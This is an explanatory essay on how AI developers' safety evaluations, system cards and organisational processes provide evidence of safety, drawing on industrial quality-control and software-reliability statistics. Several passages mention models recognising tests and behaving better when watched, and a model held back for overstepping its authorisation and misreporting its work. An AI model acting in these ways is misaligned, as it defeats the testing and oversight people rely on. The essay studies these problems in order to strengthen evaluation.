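# Model safety evaluations and organisational safety processes at AI developers

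## Three layers of safety work at an AI developer

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run model safety evaluations, which test new models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release. Their staff check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether it can break into computer networks, and whether it deceives people or gets around limits the developer has set. The developers publish many of the results, and outsiders often judge a developer by them.

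Testing is only part of safety work at an AI developer. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), compiled by officials before that year's AI Safety Summit, lists nine processes. One covers both model evaluation and red teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Others include securing the model's files, auditing training data, giving outsiders ways to report weaknesses, and monitoring for misuse after release. The entry on "responsible capability scaling" also covers record-keeping, internal risk governance and independent audits.

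Safety work at an AI developer falls into three layers. The first is testing the model to learn what it can do and how easily its safeguards fail. The second is process controls, which cover how people build, change and release the model, including who may approve a change, which version went to the testers and who signs off. The third is organisational quality, meaning the governance, competence, incentives and safety culture (the shared habits and beliefs about safety) that decide whether the controls still work under pressure. It includes whether anyone has the power to delay a launch, whether the testers know their subject, and whether engineers who raise concerns are heard or learn to keep quiet.

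An outsider's reasons for confidence fall into the same three layers. A driver might trust a bridge because heavy lorries have crossed it (product assurance), because inspectors watched every weld (process assurance), or because the firm that built it is competent and doesn't cut corners when money runs short (organisational assurance).

### One model from training to release and after

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example of how the layers work because Anthropic described its decisions about the model in some detail in an April 2026 system card. A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

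Anthropic's engineers trained the model on text from the web, other public and private datasets, and material generated by other models, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. They saved snapshots of the model during training and kept a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, for testing. The snapshots and the data stay inside the company. The public description of the training is less than a page long and doesn't give enough detail to reconstruct the process.

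Early signs suggested that the model was very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems. So, for the first time, staff spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before colleagues could use it widely. This review is a clear example of a process control. The model passed, and an early version went into internal use on February 24. The public learned of this in April, when Anthropic also admitted that it had found problems in its safety processes after using the model internally.

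Subject experts tested several snapshots of the model so they could see the trend as well as the end point. They used automated tasks, expert red teaming, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. Outside groups, including government bodies, also ran tests. At Anthropic, the experts then usually write up their findings, colleagues criticise the write-up, and the file goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for the company's safety policy and makes the final determination about risk. The public system card contains the conclusions and much of the evidence, but not the internal argument.

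The tests had shown that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners for defensive work and kept it off general sale. The company says in a footnote that its written policy did not require this, so even after the testers found the danger, managers had to choose to restrict the model.

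Safety work continues after a model is released. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, commits the company to a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and the public receives a redacted version. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on these breach reports. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were good.

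Risk assessments also change. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) as very low. By September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk as low. Anthropic attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a dated change log, which makes later corrections easy to follow. OpenAI released the model on September 3, 2026. An entry from September 9 states that an absence of observed failures in the alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On September 22, OpenAI replaced the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. For the nineteen days before that, readers who relied on the old scores had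 no obvious way to know they were wrong.

### The documents that outsiders read

System cards have grown long. Anthropic's September card runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, from weapons-related abilities to the model's possible welfare. OpenAI's November card, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has sections on internal deployment, threat modelling and safeguards alongside the test results, so a current card contains some evidence about the developer's safety processes as well as the model. A card is still the developer's own account, and Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations in its September card in-house.

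A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at set thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, covers twelve of them. All twelve include some form of accountability, nine set thresholds of dangerous ability, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to testing that does not underestimate the model's abilities. At OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model at the "High" threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. California law now requires large developers to publish such a framework, but each company still writes its own and can change it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis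 from a research centre on AI governance, Anthropic's original policy was to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Since February 2026 the company has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace of development.

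A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore platforms have long written them for regulators, and Google DeepMind has published one for AI. Anthropic does not use the term in its policy, but it makes a similar recommendation, that at each threshold a developer "should make a strong argument" that a particular catastrophe will not follow. For sabotage by the AI system, Anthropic thinks the argument can be simple while the risk is merely plausible, and can rely on what the model is unable to do. Later it will probably have to combine tests of ability, evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive, code review, and monitoring of how the company uses the model internally. For the most advanced systems, Anthropic wants controls that bind even the chief executive. An argument of this kind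 draws on all three layers, and a gap in any one weakens it. System cards and frameworks do not have to meet this standard, since a developer can report its tests accurately or state its policy clearly without showing that the model is safe.

### Results and the quality of the testing

An evaluation result is what a test found about the model, such as a failure rate or a pass. Evaluation quality is how well people chose, ran, interpreted and reported the tests, whatever they found. Readers of system cards easily confuse the two, because a reassuring result makes the testing look well done.

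GPT-6 Astra shows how these layers can differ. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws and devise attacks across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The result is alarming, but it reflects well on the testing. Less thorough testing might have missed it, leaving the company with less reason to tighten its controls on the model.

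If a tester asks a finished model, with its safeguards on, to plan how to obtain a pathogen, the model may refuse and score close to zero. The tester could then wrongly conclude that a dangerous model lacks the ability. Anthropic's testers found that refusals lowered scores on some of their biology tests, so they took several of the figures for Mythos 5.1 from a helpful-only version. They report scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the company's threshold of 0.80 for a notable score.

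Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out the most a model can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's testing institute, UK AISI, lists the main methods: better prompts, extra training on the task, breaking the safeguards, and connecting the model to software tools. These methods take time. The institute's lightest automated tests take a few days and give low confidence, while its heaviest, with full expert red teaming, can take several weeks. Writing before February 2025, the institute still thought its testing fell far short of what a determined user could get out of a model, and thought the science too young for tests to certify a system as safe.

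Small differences in scores may reflect the test more than the model. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that slight changes in a prompt's wording can shift results considerably. Anthropic's September card has a related example involving two older models. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on a virology question set, but trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 after Anthropic updated its version of the set. Anthropic does not regard gaps of this size as meaningful.

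Interpreting results also leaves room for judgement. On a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds. The company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and used simulated people as targets. These reasons are fair but also convenient for the company, and the card gives readers little information for judging how much that matters.

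### Three questions that people run together

Good test results may reflect a careful safety process, but they can also have other causes. The test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. The commentator Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve, and so treats unchanged scores from one model to the next as a decline. A developer may also fix only the particular fault that a test exposes. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, describes an early variant of the model that, with the separate filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. This exchange is a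 good sign about the arrangement between the two organisations, but the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI by then knew what the model had got wrong.

In judging whether good testing indicates a good organisation, the testers' skill and candour matter far more than the scores. A company that pays for expert red teams and publishes its own mistakes has shown something about its priorities. But the testers may not make the final decisions, and managers could overrule even excellent ones. At OpenAI, The Decoder reports, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides. Decisions that involve a sacrifice by the company are stronger evidence for an outsider. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within its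 authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. That is a single decision, though, and the explanation for it comes from OpenAI.

A test may be worth less when a weak organisation runs it, because someone reading a system card cannot repeat most of the tests. They have to trust that the testers tried hard, that the company released the version it tested, and that nobody left out unfavourable runs. Late in testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities. The public knows this only because people at the company looked for such errors and chose to publish them. Outside testers reduce this reliance on the developer but don't remove it. SecureBio, for example, worked on variants that OpenAI supplied, and delivered its preliminary findings four days after it first got access.

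Someone can think that evaluation scores reveal little about a company and also that the scores are worth little unless the company is sound. But anyone who holds the second view should be wary of using scores as evidence that the developer is trustworthy. If they believed the scores because the company seemed trustworthy, the scores add little evidence that it is.

### Donabedian's scheme

Health care researchers faced these problems decades earlier. In 1966 the physician Avedis Donabedian sorted evidence about the quality of care into structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting, including the staff, the equipment and how the hospital runs. Process is what clinicians do for the patient, and outcome is what happens to the patient's health.

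Structure matches the organisation and process matches the controls on building and release, but outcome fits less neatly. A patient's recovery is the goal of medicine, whereas a score before release is a forecast of how a model will behave once people use it. The real outcome is whether harm follows. Testing is also part of a developer's process and can be done well or badly, so one system card can hold evidence about the product, in its scores, and about the process, in how carefully the tests were done.

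Donabedian did not think that structure, process or outcome could simply be used as a measure of the others. Patients can recover despite bad treatment or die despite good treatment, and a well-equipped hospital can provide poor care. He thought good structure makes good process more likely, and good process makes a good outcome more likely, but that researchers have to establish those links before anyone relies on them.

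## What samples of output reveal about the process behind them

Factories are a good place to establish links between output and the process behind it, because a production line turns out thousands of nearly identical items and an inspector can count how many fail. In the 1920s, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system, developed acceptance sampling, which uses these counts to help a buyer decide whether to take a batch of goods, and the control chart, which uses them to help a manufacturer judge whether its process is running steadily.

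### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, used probability theory to keep bad batches, or lots, away from buyers for as little inspection as possible. Suppose a buyer receives a lot of several thousand switches. An inspector picks 50 at random, tests them, and accepts the lot if at most one fails. If a fraction p of the switches is defective, the general formula in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a guide from the US standards agency, reduces to two terms:

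Chance of accepting the lot = (1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹

The first term is the chance that no switch fails, and the second is the chance that exactly one does. At a defect rate of 1%, they are 0.605 and 0.306, so the inspector accepts the lot about 91% of the time. The inspector also accepts about 28% of lots with a 5% defect rate, but only about 3% of lots with a 10% defect rate.

One accepted lot reveals little about the factory. Five accepted lots in a row reveal much more, because a factory with a 1% defect rate would produce such a run about 63% of the time, and a factory with a 5% defect rate would do so less than 0.2% of the time. This inference holds only if the same process made all five lots.

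*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) contains ready-made plans that the telephone companies had been using. In one example, a buyer of 1,000-item lots wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a lot that is 3% defective. Testing 75 items and allowing no defects would meet this limit, as would testing 170 and allowing two. But if 0.45% of the factory's items are normally defective, the smaller sample would fail 29% of its lots and the larger one only 4%. Inspectors have to check every remaining item in a failed lot, so the larger sample means less work overall. The inspector therefore needs to know how the process usually performs before choosing the best plan.

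Dodge and Romig found that the expense of checking whole lots led factories to control quality during production. The tests improved the process by making bad work expensive, which is different from revealing how good the process was.

It's also easy to read too much into a single rejection. *Inspection Procedures*, from the handbook of Western Electric, the telephone system's manufacturing company, describes an inspector who takes samples of 100 from goods that are 4% defective and allows up to five failures in each. The inspector rejects about a fifth of the lots, although they are no worse than the rest. Dodge and Romig therefore used the failure count only to decide what to do with a lot, not to estimate its quality.

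The American statistician W. Edwards Deming (1942), in *On a classification of the problems of statistical inference*, distinguished predictions about a batch of goods that already exists from predictions about a process, which cover goods that a factory may not have made yet. Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, added that a question is about the batch if checking every item would fully answer it. A complete check of last week's output settles what that output was like but is inconclusive about the process, because next week's materials, machines and weather may differ.

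### Control charts

A record over time can help close that gap, which sampling theory can't close alone. *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (Shewhart, 1931) begins with the example of handwriting. Someone who writes the letter *a* repeatedly can't make every copy the same, yet the copies vary within a range that is recognisably that person's. Shewhart calls a process "controlled" when people can use past experience to predict, within limits, how it will vary.

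Many small, unknown influences produce this steady scatter, and Shewhart called them chance causes. An assignable cause is something specific that an engineer can find and remove, such as a worn tool or a bad delivery of material. A control chart is a way of telling when to look for one. Shewhart gives a year of inspection results for two telephone products:

| Month | Product A: failed / inspected | Rate | Product B: failed / inspected | Rate |
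|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 / 527 | 0.8% | 1 / 169 | 0.6% |
| February | 5 / 610 | 0.8% | 3 / 99 | 3.0% |
| March | 5 / 428 | 1.2% | 1 / 208 | 0.5% |
| April | 2 / 400 | 0.5% | 1 / 196 | 0.5% |
| May | 15 / 498 | 3.0% | 1 / 132 | 0.8% |
| June | 3 / 500 | 0.6% | 1 / 89 | 1.1% |
| July | 3 / 395 | 0.8% | 1 / 167 | 0.6% |
| August | 2 / 393 | 0.5% | 1 / 200 | 0.5% |
| September | 3 / 625 | 0.5% | 2 / 171 | 1.2% |
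| October | 13 / 465 | 2.8% | 1 / 122 | 0.8% |
| November | 5 / 446 | 1.1% | 3 / 107 | 2.8% |
| December | 3 / 510 | 0.6% | 1 / 132 | 0.8% |

A common rule puts the upper limit three standard deviations above the average, at p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the average failure rate and n the number inspected. For product A, with an average of 1.1% and about 483 items a month, the limit is 2.5%. The rates for May and October are above it, so an engineer should look for a cause. Product B also had months at 3.0% and 2.8%, but its samples were much smaller and its limit is 3.3%, so neither month is above it. Something may have gone wrong with product B too, but its samples are too small to tell.

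Shewhart acknowledged that no theory proves where the limits belong, and that engineers have to find out whether they work. In one trial on electrical insulation, engineers took 204 measurements and plotted the averages of successive groups of four. Several fell outside the limits. The engineers found and removed several causes, and the next set of results stayed inside. They kept searching and found no more causes. The trial is good evidence that the limits work because the engineers looked for causes even after the results stayed inside them.

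A larger trial covered about thirty mass-produced telephone parts. Between 1923–24 and 1926, the share of results under control rose from 68% to 84%, and the average defect rate fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. The trial had no comparison group, so other improvements at the factories could explain some of the fall.

### Common causes and process capability

Deming renamed assignable causes "special causes" and paid more attention to the causes that remained after those were removed. Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, describes 20 workers doing the same job, whose defect rates all scatter around 2% with nobody standing out. Telling them to be more careful won't help, because they share materials, machines, lighting and instructions that only management can change. Deming called faults in these shared conditions "common causes" and thought managers routinely blamed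 workers for them.

Comparing failure rates across all 20 workers can distinguish a careless worker from a badly run factory, which one worker's rate alone can't do. This comparison is about as close as a count of defects comes to measuring the organisation.

Process capability is the quality that a stable process delivers when people run it properly. Western Electric gives the example of a process that could run at 2% defective but is running at 12% because of carelessness. Better discipline would remove ten of those points, but removing the other two would require changing the process itself. Deming held that a process has no measurable capability until it is under control, because until then its past results are a poor guide to its future ones. A process can be under control and still be dangerous, as in a factory where a steady 2% of the brakes are defective.

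### When output is evidence about the process

Western Electric's acceptance probabilities apply only if every item is equally likely to be sampled. Deming thought that when someone picks the items by judgement, the resulting estimate of how many items in the batch are faulty is worth no more than "the reputation of the man that signs the report". A buyer who lets the factory choose the sample therefore still has to trust the factory.

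The process also has to stay the same. Dodge and Romig advised inspectors not to mix goods made from different materials or by different methods in one lot. Deming describes an airline that wrote that its new aircraft would have 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before they entered service. He asks how past tests could cover every future condition. Extending a result beyond the range of the tests requires knowledge of the subject, such as engineering or medicine, because statistics gives no way to do it.

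Sampling also requires many comparable items, so an engineer can't calculate a defect rate from one bridge. The sampling tables work best for goods that a factory makes more or less continuously.

Finally, the maker must not be able to tune the product to the test. Random selection helps because a factory that doesn't know which switches the inspector will pick has to make all of them well, but this doesn't work if every item can be built to do well only under test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars were. Western Electric kept its inspectors in a separate organisation from the people who made the goods, which protects against pressure on the inspectors but not against a product designed around a known test.

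### Deming's case against relying on inspection

In *Out of the Crisis* (1982), Deming told managers to stop depending on inspection to achieve quality. His central argument, which Hunter quotes in *Inspection is too late*, is that a product's quality, good or bad, is already there by the time anyone inspects it. Deming credited Dodge, one of the inventors of acceptance sampling, with the line that nobody can inspect quality into a product. Hunter thinks inspection is still useful for learning about the process, but objects to using it to filter out bad goods.

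Human inspectors also miss defects. Western Electric found that inspectors who check everything get tired, and that goods that had passed a complete check sometimes contained a surprising number of defects. Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, adds that responsibility is diluted when several inspectors check the same product.

Factories still inspect their products. Baudin notes that the best car makers test every engine before assembly, and that Deming made an exception for integrated circuits because nobody knew how to make them without defects. The Western Electric handbook, which is older than Deming's book, said that a company could reduce inspection but never eliminate it. It allowed inspectors to check every unit when a defect could injure someone, or when production was new or very limited.

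If a check costs $1 and a missed defect costs $10,000, checking every item saves money whenever more than one in 10,000 is defective, assuming the check catches the defect. For a failure that kills people, the break-even rate is lower still. But some of the most important properties can't be checked on every item, because the test destroys it. A fuse can't be installed after a test has blown it to confirm that it blows at the right current. Shewhart saw assuring the quality of such items as one of the main uses of process control, since the buyer of a fuse has to rely on how the factory has made the others.

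### Applying the conditions to AI models

Before applying any of this to AI, someone has to decide whether the items are a model's answers or a developer's models. A test with 10,000 prompts gives a large sample of one model's answers but covers only one of the developer's models.

The conditions hold fairly well for answers. The model's files don't change from one prompt to the next, so in that respect the model is steadier than any machine tool. If testers draw prompts at random from real use, the arithmetic for switches applies directly, and a model that mishandles 5% of requests would pass the 50-item test more than a quarter of the time.

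Safety testers usually want to know about rare and dangerous requests, and experts write many of those prompts by hand, which is sampling by judgement. Prompts built from the same template also tend to succeed or fail together. If a tester writes 50 templates with ten variants each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 prompts carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. Attackers don't choose prompts at random either. If they can keep rewording a request until it works, a failure rate of one in a thousand offers little protection.

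Each condition for inferring a process from its output is doubtful when the outputs are a developer's models. A developer releases only a handful of models a year, and outsiders see only the ones it chose to release. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it protected its users but also kept a weak result out of the record of released models. Developers also deliberately change their data and training methods between versions, so successive models don't come from the same production process. The organisation may stay the same, including its people, review steps and willingness to delay, and any inference from an old model to a new one has to rest mostly on that continuity.

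Tuning a model to its tests is hard to avoid even when everyone is honest, as when OpenAI fixed the weakness that SecureBio had reported. In Dodge and Romig's sampling plans, when a sample fails, the inspector checks the whole lot, so the repairs reach every defect. But no one can check every possible prompt, so testers need new prompts on the same subject to learn whether a developer has fixed the general weakness or only the reported cases.

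Testing each new model thoroughly is still the right response to these difficulties, and it matches Western Electric's rule for new or limited production. It protects the people who will use that model, but on statistical grounds alone, it reveals very little about whether the next model will be safe.

### What a series of versions could add

If testers give every version of a model the same kind of test, they can plot each version's failure rate on a chart. Suppose they use 500 fresh, independent prompts each time and the average failure rate is 2%. The upper limit of the usual variation is then 3.9%, so a version that fails on 3% of prompts is within the normal range, but one that fails on 5% needs an explanation.

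There is always a possible explanation for an AI model's results, because the developer has just changed something. It is more useful to ask whether the developer predicted the result. Shewhart defined control as being able to predict within limits. A developer could record the failure rate it expects before each test and let outsiders compare the forecast with the result. If its forecasts stayed accurate while its methods changed, that would be real evidence that its staff understand what their process does. A single evaluation can't provide this evidence, however good the score.

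A series of system cards can also separate special causes, which are specific to one incident, from common causes, which are part of the process. OpenAI misconfigured one health benchmark for GPT-6 Astra, a mistake any developer could make once. If similar mistakes appeared in most of a company's system cards, across different teams and tests, the more likely cause would be something the teams share, such as short deadlines or weak review, which only management could fix. Likewise, a fault that keeps returning after the developer has fixed it points to a problem with how the company controls changes.

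Evaluation results have to be kept in order because, as Deming points out, an average and a standard deviation don't depend on the order of the data and so hide trends. Suppose five successive versions of a model have failure rates of 1.0%, 1.4%, 1.8%, 2.2% and 2.6% on 500 prompts. Each increase is small enough to be chance, and a developer that compares each version only with its predecessor could fairly describe every change as insignificant in its system cards. But if the underlying failure rate weren't changing, five results would fall in rising order only about once in 120 times.

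The test also has to stay comparable. When Anthropic updated its virology question set, the ranking of two older models reversed. Because the company had scores for both models on both sets, readers could see that the reversal came from the change in the test. Developers can also collect more data points than outsiders by testing internal builds and snapshots from training, but snapshots from a single training run share most of their history, so they provide less evidence than separate models.

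Even in a long and steady series, failure rates might fall because models are getting safer or because they are getting better at recognising tests. For the rarest and worst outcomes, every point on the chart would probably be zero, whether the true rate was one in ten thousand or one in a million. This is why statisticians use Bayesian methods when tests produce no failures.

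## How far testing alone can go, and what evidence about development adds

Suppose a model passes n tests on prompts drawn at random from real use. If the tests are independent and the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np) and e⁻³ is about 0.05. The tester can therefore have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, this upper limit is about 1%.

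Here, 95% confidence means only that a model that fails on 1% of requests would pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time. The chance that a particular model with a clean record has that failure rate depends on how common such models are to begin with, which the tests can't show.

Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. But a trial can also record zero cases because nobody looked, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine medical studies, advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were. Similarly, if the person or program grading a model's answers doesn't recognise some kind of harmful answer, the count for that kind will be zero however many tests the developer runs.

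Even with perfect grading, testing can miss failure rates that matter at scale. A million tests without a failure put the failure rate below about three in a million, but a model that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail 300 times a day. In tests for dangerous abilities, a single success shows that the model has the ability, but a long run of unsuccessful attempts only puts an upper limit on how often it succeeds with the prompts, tools and effort the testers used.

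### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated how long a program that has never failed is likely to keep going. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, λ per hour, so the chance of no failure in t₀ hours is e^(−λt₀). To represent an observer who knows nothing about the program, they gave every value of λ equal weight. After t₀ clean hours, Bayes' rule changes the weight on each value to t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over these weights gives a simple result:

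Chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. For a 90% chance, it must already have run for 9,000 hours without failing, and for a 99% chance, 99,000 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this starting point is unrealistic, since it gives absurdly high failure rates as much weight as low ones. They therefore also worked out what an observer would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program had a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer already put the chance at 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours raised it by only four percentage points.

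Regulators want catastrophic failures in airliners to occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000. Under the usual hourly requirement the waits are a tenth as long, but engineers testing ten copies would still expect to wait about 11,400 years. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

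Littlewood and Strigini also examined whether engineers could get around the problem by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find common bugs first, so those that remain are rarer and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

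Engineers can also have separate teams write the same program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. An AI developer makes the same assumption of independence when it multiplies the miss rates of two safety filters to estimate how often both will miss.

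Computers have since become much faster, which makes longer tests practical. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that this had moved the limits of what testing can show. They thought doubts about the test setup and the grading then mattered more than the number of tests.

### Evidence about development as prior belief

If a feasible amount of testing can't give enough confidence in a product, engineers usually get the rest from evidence about its development, including the methods used, the simplicity of the design and who checked it. In a Bayesian calculation, this evidence informs the prior, which is what someone believes before seeing the test results.

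A developer's track record gives only limited confidence that its next project will succeed. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and an observer started with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next project succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes out of five give 86%, and reaching 95% takes 18 in a row. They considered even these figures optimistic, because the formula treats all projects as alike and nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are.

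Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, found a cautious way to use an expert's opinion. The expert gives a failure probability, y, and a confidence, 1 − x, that the true figure is no higher. The worst case consistent with this opinion is that the system fails with probability y if the expert is right and fails every time if the expert is wrong:

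Worst-case chance of failure = y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

An expert who is 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses can therefore claim a failure rate no lower than about 1%. Nearly all of that 1% comes from the chance that the expert is wrong. To claim a rate of one in 1,000, an expert who believes the rate is at most one in 10,000 would need to be 99.91% confident of it.

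A few tests help a great deal at this point. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system's failure probability is at most 0.0005. Before testing, the worst-case failure probability is 0.0105. After 50 tests without a failure, it falls to 0.00057, because the tests would almost certainly have caught a system that failed always or often. Neither the tests nor the expert's prior confidence could support such a low figure alone.

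The worst case based on this single opinion never falls below the expert's original 0.0005, however many tests the system passes. To lower it further, the expert has to state another belief. This could be a level of confidence in a stricter figure, but Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at judging such extremes. It could also be some chance that the system has no faults. That may be reasonable for a short program with a simple job and a mathematical proof of correctness, but it is hard to defend for a large language model.

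The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s shows how such judgements work in practice. The original requirement was that the software in its main protection system should fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Industry experts couldn't agree that the testing, the analysis of the code and the quality of the production process supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted the weaker claim on evidence that included the production process and analysis of the code. Engineers did not run extensive tests that matched real use until after the reactor had its licence. In this one case, those tests supported the figure the regulators had already accepted.

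### A worked example with two developers

Suppose a good development process produces models that fail on one request in 100,000, and a poor one produces models that fail on one in 100. An outsider who doesn't know which process a developer has sees its model pass 300 independent tests.

A model from the good process would pass all 300 with probability 0.997, and one from the poor process with probability 0.049. Passing all 300 is therefore about 20 times as probable if the process is good, and the outsider multiplies their prior odds by this likelihood ratio to get the new odds. Now suppose a poor developer can tune its model to the tests, or choose which tests to report, and so passes 90% of the time without making the model any safer in real use.

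| Poor developer's situation | Its chance of passing | Likelihood ratio | Belief in a good process, starting at 50% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't influence the tests | 4.9% | 20 | 95% | 69% |
| Can tune the model or choose the tests | 90% | 1.1 | 53% | 11% |

The effect on expected safety is just as large. An outsider who starts at 50% expects about one failure in 200 requests before any results. A pass lowers this to about one in 2,100 if the developer couldn't influence the tests, but only to about one in 210 if it could. In every case, most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the process is poor.

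More tests of the same kind won't solve this. If a poor developer can get through 3,000 tests as easily as 300, the ratio stays near 1. Even if the outsider thinks there is only a 20% chance that a poor developer would tune its model, the ratio for 300 tests drops from 20 to about 4.6, and no number of further tests can raise it much above 5.5.

The example also overstates how much testing can show, because it includes only two kinds of process. A mediocre process that produces one failure in 1,000 would pass 300 honest tests about 74% of the time, so a pass is only weak evidence that a process is good rather than mediocre.

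Evidence about the developer's process therefore affects the prior belief, since careful work makes a low failure rate more likely. It also affects the likelihood ratio, since records of who chose the tests, which version the testers received and what the developer did after failed runs show how easily a bad model could have passed. An outside tester can bring the ratio back towards 20 without trusting the developer's account by writing new prompts, keeping them secret and confirming that the tested version is the released one.

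### The objection that nobody has the numbers

Some safety engineers reject this kind of calculation. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini report that practitioners they respect think it is infeasible to measure the probability of failure from design faults, and that asking for such figures wastes money and encourages self-delusion. Some of the best support for this serious objection comes from Littlewood and Strigini themselves. They found it astonishing that engineers who rely on IEC 61508, an international safety standard, still couldn't agree on how reliable a system built to the standard is. In *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), they had written that little was known about how much reliability the various development and checking techniques add.

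They answer that leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the uncertainty. An engineer who prefers one set of practices to another is claiming that systems built that way will fail less often, which is a claim about probability. They also think people have misread what process evidence supports. Finding and removing bugs makes it more likely that none are left, but it doesn't directly show that a system fails once in 10,000 uses rather than once in 1,000.

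Bishop and colleagues make the task easier by asking an expert for one figure and a level of confidence, whereas a full Bayesian analysis would need a probability for every possible failure rate. Ashmore, writing from a British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case.

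Aviation offers some evidence that careful development can make software more reliable than testing could prove. Littlewood and Strigini's 2000 survey cites a tentative estimate of one failure per 10 million to 100 million hours for aircraft software in service. The estimate covers systems whose failures had prompted official safety directives, so other systems may have done better. It doesn't show which of the developers' practices made the software reliable.

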